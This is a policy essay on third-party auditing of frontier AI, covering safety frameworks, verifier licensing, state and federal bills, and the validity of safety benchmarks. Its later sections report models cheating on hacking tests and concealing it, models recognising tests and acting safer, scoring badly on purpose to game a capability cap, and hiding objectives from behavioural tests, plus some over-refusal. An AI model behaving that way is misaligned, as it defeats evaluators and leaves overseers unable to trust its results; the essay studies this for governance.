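Auditing standards might help expose vague promises in safety frameworks. A promise of "appropriate expert testing" falls short of ICAEW's guidance on reliable criteria, since one auditor might accept 20 hours and another might require 500. If accountants treat such guidance as part of the "generally accepted" standards, they could refuse to give a favorable opinion on that promise and explain that it is too vague to audit. The guidance would not help with a promise of exactly 20 hours of testing, which is clear but may be useless.

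The auditor needs criteria from outside the company to catch that developer. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and criteria, not just check the ones a company has chosen, and would have them compare the company with its industry's best practices. If the other frontier developers all spend at least 200 hours on testing, the auditor can report that this one spends at most a tenth as much. The comparison doesn't help if they all spend 20, and somebody then has to ask how much testing the danger requires.

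An Illinois auditor already has to assess internal controls in detail, but the recommendations the Act requires are about complying with the law, and a weak framework may comply. Legislators could also require auditors to judge whether the framework is adequate, by asking whether the remaining risk would be acceptable if the company followed it perfectly. METR has tested the substance of Anthropic's claims about risk and disagreed in public, which suggests that outsiders can do this kind of analysis.

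The report should give the answers on compliance and adequacy separately. A single verdict would not distinguish a developer that kept every promise in a poor framework from one that broke a few in an excellent framework. The developer with 160 hours would have a deviation on compliance but might do well on adequacy, while its rival with 20 would have no deviation but might do poorly on adequacy. Separate answers would also remove much of the reward for promising less.

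But an auditor who judges adequacy needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and the Illinois Act does not specify this. One auditor might accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, while another might accept only one in a million. They could then reach opposite verdicts on the same framework even if they agreed on every fact. California's SB 813 and several federal bills would give outside verifiers or a regulator a larger role in setting that limit.

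## Who should set the minimum: private verifiers, industry or a public regulator

If two competent auditors can differ a hundredfold about how much risk is acceptable, someone other than the auditor has to set the limit. Supporters of private verifiers want the government to specify an outcome and license private companies to check that developers achieve it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write standards together. Others want a public regulator that writes the rules itself and can stop a company from releasing a model.

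### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They said that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies to account. Under their proposal, a government would choose the outcomes, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators would compete for the companies' business.

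Verifiers could use different methods to test a model against the invented limit from earlier, an average of one attack in 50 years with a model's help. One verifier might pay 40 biologists to spend two weeks trying to get weapon instructions from the model. Another might write software that does the job overnight for a tenth of the price. If the software finds as many dangers, developers will switch to the second verifier, and the first will have to improve its method. If the law required 40 biologists, developers would have to keep hiring them until the legislature amended it.

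American bills call these private assessors independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for them, wants one public standard, competing verifiers that can improve their methods, and a government that revokes the licences of verifiers whose work proves poor in practice. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices change.

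This division of labour depends on how precisely the government states the outcome. If the limit is one attack in 50 years, two verifiers might estimate the chance of an attack differently, but neither could change the limit. Fathom praises the public standard in the federal FRONTIER Act, which is "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". A verifier has to decide what "adequate" means to apply that standard, so verifiers could compete on how much risk they accept as well as on how they measure it.

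### How California's SB 813 lost its minimum

California came close to publishing its own minimum through SB 813, a bill written by Senator Jerry McNerney and sponsored by Fathom. Under the June 16, 2026 version, a new state commission would have published two kinds of standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). A "minimum compliance standard" would have set out how to judge whether an AI system met the requirements of state law. An "advanced safety standard" would have covered systems that substantially exceeded those requirements and followed emerging best practices. Any AI auditor could have checked systems against the minimum, while IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standard.

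California already requires operators of companion chatbots, for example, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A minimum compliance standard could have specified how auditors should check that the protocol exists and works. An advanced standard could have required more, such as a low rate of harmful answers in long conversations.

Committee amendments in July kept both tiers. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists three more rounds of amendments in August, which removed the commission and both of its standards. The Assembly passed the amended bill 67 to 6, and the governor signed it on September 9. The table compares the June version with the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

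| | June 2026 version | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scheme | A new seven-member commission | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Who writes the criteria | The commission, in its two tiers of standards | Each would-be IVO proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods |
| Acceptable risk | A level "appropriate" to the system's purpose, uses and possible harms | Not stated |
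| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| Effect in court | Failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself | The same, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Deadline | Commission in place by July 1, 2027 | Criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028 |

The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the June version unless legislators amended it. It argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation. If regulation, it wanted the usual safeguards, such as public comment and court review. TechNet, a trade association, objected that developers would face a different set of "best practices" in each state, and pointed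 to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

The Chamber was right that seven people could not do the work alone, but the commission could have hired staff or relied on working groups, as the committee suggested. Established standards bodies are also slow, as the EU's wait for its AI standards showed. When the Chamber and TechNet opposed AB 1405, a companion bill on AI auditors, they complained partly that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. Somebody has to write those standards, and the enacted SB 813 does not give anyone that job.

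Under the enacted law, one applicant could propose to approve models that give at most five usable weapon instructions in 1,000 attempts, and another could propose a limit of 50. The agency must consider whether each applicant can assess risks competently and independently, and it could reject an absurd method. But it has no limit of its own, so it could designate both applicants, and developers could then choose the more lenient one. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, except that there the developer chooses the limit instead of the verifier.

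The developer could also hire nobody, because the law doesn't require developers to use an IVO. A developer that uses one gets only modest protection in court, where the audit, like compliance with industry custom, is evidence of care but not proof of it. The audit must also follow a standard "identified under" the law, but the law barely explains how the state will identify one.

The law does regulate the verifiers. An IVO may charge the developer a reasonable market rate but may not accept payment that depends on the result. It must report annually on its methods, governance and funding. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, on grounds that include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and weak cybersecurity. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that AB 1405, which the governor signed alongside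 SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

There is a reasonable case for settling who may audit before setting the minimum. Several earlier California bills, including an early version of SB 53, would have required independent audits, but none of those requirements became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this mainly to the lack of rules on who may audit and what standards they must apply. A California law now begins to address who may audit. It also requires working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards, and the responsible agency must report their findings to the legislature. Those findings could later lead to a minimum.

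### Making verification compulsory

Federal drafts would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Twice a year, a large frontier developer would have had to hire a licensed verifier to check its compliance and whether its safety framework was adequate. The verifier would have seen unredacted records and could have interviewed staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would have licensed the verifiers, reviewed their findings and referred violations to the attorney general.

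This draft fixed two weaknesses of the Illinois Act, which doesn't require auditors to judge whether a framework is adequate and lets developers withhold sensitive findings from officials. But CAISI's standards for developers would have been voluntary, so the IVO would still have had to decide what was adequate. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to ArcaMax.

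Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. It required these ongoing assessments only of "very large" frontier developers, which BillTrack50 describes as having higher revenue and development spending than large ones. It also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also ordered the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the industry.

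The July version would have blocked states from adding new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Jay Obernolte's office defended this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and TechNet had the same worry in California. A single national minimum is cheaper to comply with than 50, but if Congress sets it too low, states can't raise it.

### A standards body that the industry runs

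OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports do not describe what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

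The companies' staff know the models best, and the companies could adopt a standard without waiting for a legislature. A joint rule also removes an obstacle to caution. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model for dangerous capabilities can lose customers to its rivals in the meantime, but it loses little to them if all three have to spend those months.

Their model is FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. US law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so an expelled firm generally has to stop doing so. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

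The Authority would have neither feature at first. A developer it expelled could keep selling its models. A developer that never joined, such as Meta or xAI, could release a model without doing the three months of tests, leaving the members in the same position as before. Stan reports that the three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. So the companies are building something closer to a trade association than to FINRA, unless Congress later gives it legal powers.

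The Authority would also certify the auditors who check its three founding companies. An auditor that gave all three bad reports would still need the Authority to renew its certificate. A board with an independent majority could reduce this problem, but its independence would depend on who chooses the members.

More than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, rejected self-regulation in a letter to Senate leaders the day after OpenAI's announcement. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and asked for mandatory government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (published by ARI, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argued similarly in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already left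 social media companies to regulate themselves and that this had failed.

These critics are persuasive about who should have the final say on standards, but less so about who should draft them. Industry experts dominate many ordinary standards committees, and a regulator could adopt an Authority standard it considered strict enough, which is roughly how the EU treats harmonised standards.

### A regulator that can stop a release

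In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that a qualified third party should have to test every model above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He said the government should block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high standards. Two years earlier, Anthropic had thought it was "not obvious" what such standards should be, and wanted to find out by building a prototype.

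Aviation is an example of a minimum set by a public regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under its guidance, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of parts rather than by flying a prototype for a billion hours. For example, if a hydraulic system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

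Nobody can do that calculation for a frontier model, because it has no parts with known failure rates and its safeguards rarely fail independently. A trick that gets past a model's training may also get past the filter. Like the FAA, an AI regulator could still set the limit and require the company to show that it meets it, but the company's evidence would be much weaker than an aircraft maker's.

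Aviation also shows that a public regulator can depend too heavily on the industry. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had the authority to ground the fleet and did so after the second crash, but other countries' regulators acted first.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

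| Bill | What a developer would have to meet | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it in November | No binding federal safety standard | IVOs |
| MONITOR Act, from Schiff | Approval before each advanced model's release | IVOs |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |

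The revised FRONTIER Act and the other two bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not have done. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

The SAFE AI Act also covers more than the release of models. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would cover models that a company uses only internally, which a release test would miss.

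California may act before Congress does. In November, a report commissioned by the governor recommended that the state have the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). The governor-elect promised to work on the recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On December 7, legislators introduced several AI bills, including SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the bills, says the government could change those limits over time. California would have gone in three months from a voluntary scheme without a minimum to a proposal for some of the strictest limits anywhere.

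### Who has to prove that a model is safe

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which *Politico* published in October 2026, was much more cautious than Amodei's essay. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, the company called this last part "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

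Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic’s draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it even harder to legally stop a dangerous release.

The essay and the draft differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Under a rule like the FAA's, the company would have to wait because it has not shown that the model is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a judge that catastrophe was imminent. With such weak evidence it would probably lose, and the company could release the model.

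One argument for putting the burden of proof on the government is that a regulator that can refuse a model without much evidence can also delay a useful one for years, or punish a company that has annoyed the president. A court can check that power. But it could do so by reviewing the regulator's decision afterwards, while the model's release is on hold, so a legislature can provide for judicial review without making the government prove an imminent catastrophe first.

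Anthropic's June policy framework, published alongside the essay, usefully proposed that an evaluator publish its own review of the developer's risk report and say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and material. It also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer for money.

### Expertise and speed

Private verifiers, standards bodies and regulators would all have to recruit from the same small group of people. Someone who can test whether a model would help build a biological weapon could also work for an AI company, which can usually pay most. Licensed verifiers can at least offer higher salaries than a government agency, and can sell the same expertise to several developers. A regulator can use its legal powers to get better access to models, but that access is of little use without staff who understand what they see.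 *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* made a similar complaint about the July bill.

An industry body would probably be the fastest to publish a standard. The Authority hoped to open by early 2027, while California's agency has until January 2028 just to publish its criteria for verifiers. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. A developer that releases a model every three months could release six in that time.

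Giving a regulator emergency powers takes less time than writing a full set of standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately, without a pass mark, if the evidence were alarming enough. Emergency powers are a poor substitute for a minimum, though, because developers can't know in advance what will trigger them, and an official may hesitate to use such a drastic measure on a model that is only somewhat too dangerous.

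### Accountability and lenient verifiers

Voters can replace the legislators who set a public limit, and a company can challenge a regulator's decision in court, but the public has no such control over a private standards body. Verifiers are accountable mainly through their licences, so it matters whether the threat of losing a licence would make them strict.

Suppose a verifier earns $4 million a year in profit from each of five developers. One of them threatens to switch to a more lenient rival unless the verifier approves its model. If the verifier refuses, it loses $4 million a year. If it gives in and the government later revokes its licence, it loses all $20 million. A verifier that cares only about money will give in unless it thinks the chance of losing its licence is above 20 per cent. Real verifiers may have more scruples or care more about their reputations, but a good licensing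 scheme shouldn't rely on that.

A government could try to judge verifiers by results, as Fathom suggests. This would work for frequent harms such as fraud, because a verifier whose approved products kept stealing customers' money would soon stand out, but it would hardly work for catastrophes. By the rule of three, showing that developers cause a catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years of operation would take about 3,000 developer-years without one. With six frontier developers, that is 500 years, so a dangerously lenient verifier could have a perfect record for its entire existence.

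The government would therefore have to check some of the verifiers' work. If it re-examined one approval in ten, the verifier in the example would still give in, because its chance of losing the licence would be at most 10 per cent. If the government re-examined one in four and caught nine out of ten of the lenient approvals it checked, the chance would rise to 22.5 per cent, just enough to deter the verifier. Government testers would then need much of the expertise that the licensing system was supposed to make unnecessary, though they would do only about a quarter as much work. If lenient approvals also carried a large fine, the government could re-examine fewer.

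These checks also require a public limit. If the law only requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk "adequately", a verifier that accepted 50 dangerous answers in 1,000 can argue that it made an honest judgement, and the government will find it hard to revoke the licence. If the limit is five, the government can repeat the test and count the dangerous answers. Competing verifiers need a precise minimum more than a single public inspector does, because they can lose clients by being strict.

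A regulator could also assign verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose. Verifiers would then have no reason to be lenient to win clients, but they would also face much less pressure to find better and cheaper methods. The regulator could partly restore that pressure by giving more work to verifiers that find faults others missed.

Members of an industry body could agree on a lenient standard at the start, even without verifiers competing on leniency. The tugboat owners in Judge Hand's case, for example, could have agreed on a standard that didn't require radios. Members would resist a rule that one of them couldn't meet, so the standard might end up describing what all of them already do.

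Legislators could divide the tasks among different bodies. The government could decide how much risk is acceptable, since that is a political choice, and private verifiers could test whether a model meets the limit. Developers could contribute test methods, which outsiders would check before anyone relied on them. The MONITOR Act already combines government approval with private testing. Under any such arrangement, the regulator would approve or refuse models based largely on test scores, including scores on benchmarks designed to compare models.

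## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety well enough for a pass mark

Researchers design most benchmarks to compare AI models, but a benchmark that does this well can still be unsuitable for a pass mark. A cook whose meat thermometer reads five degrees too high can still tell which of two chickens is hotter, but may serve an undercooked one. Similarly, if a benchmark overstates every chatbot's safety by the same amount, a regulator could use it to rank ten chatbots correctly and still approve three that are too dangerous.

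### What the score measures

A maths exam full of long word problems partly tests reading, so psychologists would question its construct validity, or how well it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. The team selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, and had 29 experts answer the same questions about each one. Almost every paper had at least one weakness.

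| What the reviewers checked | What they found | Why it matters for a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 78 per cent of papers defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested | A model could pass under one definition and fail under another |
| Realism | Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks | A score on artificial tasks may not predict behaviour in use |
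| Choice of items | At least 27 per cent used some items because they were easy to obtain | The items may leave out the dangerous cases |
| Statistics | 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | Nobody can tell a narrow pass from luck |
| Evidence of validity | 53 per cent offered some | For the rest, users have to take the connection on trust |

Safety is particularly hard to define. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested property. One committee might call a chatbot harmless for refusing to discuss suicide with a frightened parent, while another might consider the refusal harmful.

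The review is less damaging to certifiers than it looks. Only 8 per cent of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and most were built by researchers who never expected anyone to refuse a product because of a score. Two reviewers reading the same paper also agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

A certifier can also choose a narrower property than harmlessness, such as whether a model's answers would help someone make nerve gas. Chemists can mostly agree on that, while people may never agree on what harmlessness is. The certificate then covers only nerve gas, and the certifier needs a separate test for each of the other dangers. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a compound property separately anyway, which counts against using a single limit for many risks, as China does.

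### Safety scores that follow capability

Researchers can also check validity statistically, by comparing how different tests rank the same models. Two tests of honesty should rank models in much the same order, and neither should rank them in the same order as a maths exam. Psychologists have used this idea since the 1950s, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to AI.

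In an earlier paper, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for safety benchmarks that fail the second half of the check. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and used principal component analysis to find the single scale along which the models differed most. They used each model's position on this scale, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, as its capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

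Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was 79 per cent for MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, and 62 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The ability tests correlated with one another at 68 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score and advertise it as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

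The models in that study are now obsolete, and the exact percentages may be too. Its recommendation that makers of safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability is still sensible. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because random scores would also have a very low correlation with capability.

A safety benchmark can still be a suitable pass mark when its scores correlate highly with general capability. If a hospital's chatbot stops recommending dangerous doses because it has become better at pharmacology, patients benefit just as much as if its developer had worked on safety. But a developer can meet such a mark by building a bigger model, which it wanted to do anyway, and the added capability may also make the model more useful to someone planning an attack. A minimum therefore needs some tests that a more capable model does not pass automatically,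 such as whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models answer correctly every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and the researchers asked each question six times.

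They used these answers to calculate a strict score, which is the chance that a model gets all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best of the 18 models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged 86 per cent on the strict score. Weaker models' scores fell much further.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
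| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The same problem arises with safety, although Humanity's First Exam is not a safety benchmark. Suppose a hospital chatbot is certified as giving the correct dose 97.8 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.978 to the power of 16, or about 70 per cent. Nurses ask about the same drug in different words all day, so the hospital needs to know how often all 16 answers are correct, as well as how often a single answer is.

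GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than 70 per cent because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. When it tries a question four times, it gives a mixture of right and wrong answers only 0.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A tester can find repeatable errors and list them on the certificate, so that the hospital knows not to ask about those drugs, but it is much harder to warn anyone about errors that occur only some of the time.

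A certificate should state whether the score is for one try or many, and for one wording or several. For dangerous requests, a strict score that requires a safe answer every time is more useful, because attackers can keep trying.

The low scores call for some caution. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at everyday tasks. People answered the original version of each question correctly 91 per cent of the time, but on a single try rather than 16, and a tired nurse might also score below 86 per cent.

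The way a benchmark scores refusals could also decide who passes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6 per cent of its runs, and the researchers counted each refusal as a failure. Without refusals, its strict score would rise from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent. If a regulator set the pass mark at 65 per cent, the model would fail if refusals counted as failures and pass if they did not.

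### How benchmarks wear out

When MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, appeared in 2020, the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9 per cent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2 per cent, and companies have since stopped reporting their results. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 per cent unless it has memorised the wrong answers. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 95 per cent, every model that hadn't memorised them would have failed.

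SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, lost its value as a benchmark for similar reasons. OpenAI said so in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Developers can train on benchmark problems unintentionally, because once people discuss a benchmark online, its problems and answers can easily end up in the next model's training data.

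Models can also cheat during the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the answer from the test's own files. Explicit rules and the threat of automatic failure reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

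The UK AI Security Institute had similar results. All five frontier models in its cyber tests cheated at least sometimes, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. The institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

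Cheating in these tests makes a model look better at hacking than it is. A regulator capping hacking ability would at least err on the side of caution, although it might block the wrong model. Where a high score counts in a product's favour, as in a reliability test, cheating would help a bad product pass. In either case, someone has to read the test records before anyone relies on the score.

### The dispute over perplexity

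In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not require a set of questions. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure of the next fragment of text as a person guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

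This would cap capability rather than set a pass mark for safety, but a company could still be stopped because of a single number. Loss has remained a remarkably good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It also has some connection with ability. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

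Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and teaches it to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, as Lorica points out, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

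A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

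The numbers are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and one company's code might be much more predictable than the other's. OpenAI's 0.76 therefore has no known equivalent at Anthropic.

A company could also game the limit by making its model score badly on purpose, which is usually easier than earning the high score a pass mark requires. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could build a very capable model without the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think the proposal would do some good alongside other measures, though less than other ways of slowing down.

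Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made after the first stage of training, and suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan would add outside evaluators. So they disagree more about how much a limit can rely on loss than about whether loss is informative.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and clean their exhaust properly only during them. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, and an implausible scenario, such as a company leaving all its secrets in one unlocked folder, may also suggest to the model that it is being tested.

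Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 5 per cent of real requests but never gives one when it recognises a test question. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test questions, its measured failure rate will be 1 per cent. In general, the measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of test questions that the model did not recognise.

A tester who knew that share could correct the score by dividing 1 per cent by 0.2 to get 5 per cent. But the share is hard to know, because the tester can only count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, and the model may recognise one without mentioning it. The questions it doesn't recognise may also differ from the others, for instance by being less dangerous, which would make the correction inaccurate.

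Recognizing a test could also lower a model's safety score, because a model that thinks a situation is fictional may see no harm in playing along. Testers can make their questions more realistic by copying the style of real conversations, including spelling mistakes. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognized the test.

### Claims that tests of behaviour cannot verify

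A stronger version of this objection concerns models that hide something. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and policies increasingly call for evidence of properties that no test of behaviour can establish, such as the absence of a hidden objective. Tests record only what a model does. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one, so the tester cannot tell them apart.

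Seth and Sankarapu's argument covers only some claims. They accept that tests of behaviour can show that a model has a capability, and can set bounds on how biased it is. For example, a tester who gets a working cyberattack from a model has proved that it can write one. But proving that something is absent is difficult when the model may have a reason to hide it.

A test can be useful without verifying that a model is safe. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that testing would expose such a model 60 per cent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If testing would expose the model only 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 9.5 per cent. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how well the model can hide its objective, and more capable models are likely to be better at this.

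The paper also overstates what some current laws demand. It rates California's SB 53 the worst of its seven main examples, on the grounds that outside assessors lack the access to a model that the law's claims presuppose. But SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. The argument applies better to a future certificate stating that a model has none.

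Seth and Sankarapu want assessors to look inside the model as well. One way is to use a linear probe, a simple detector that researchers train on the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Probes require access to the model's internals, which assessors usually don't have. They also require training examples of known deception, and a model's real deception may look different. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap, and propose a pilot in which developers voluntarily give assessors access.

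### Hidden questions and sealed hardware

Testers usually keep questions secret to prevent leaks. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only 112 of their 544 questions. But testing a model on its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer. The developer could promise not to look at them, but the buyer would then have to trust the developer too.

Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage, but the new ones may be harder or easier than the old, so a 2 per cent failure rate on June's questions may not be equivalent to 2 per cent on December's. To keep a pass mark steady, a tester could run a few older models on both sets and adjust for the difference in their results.

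There is also a technical way to keep the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. The developer supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and the hardware signs the results so that outsiders can check which model took which test.

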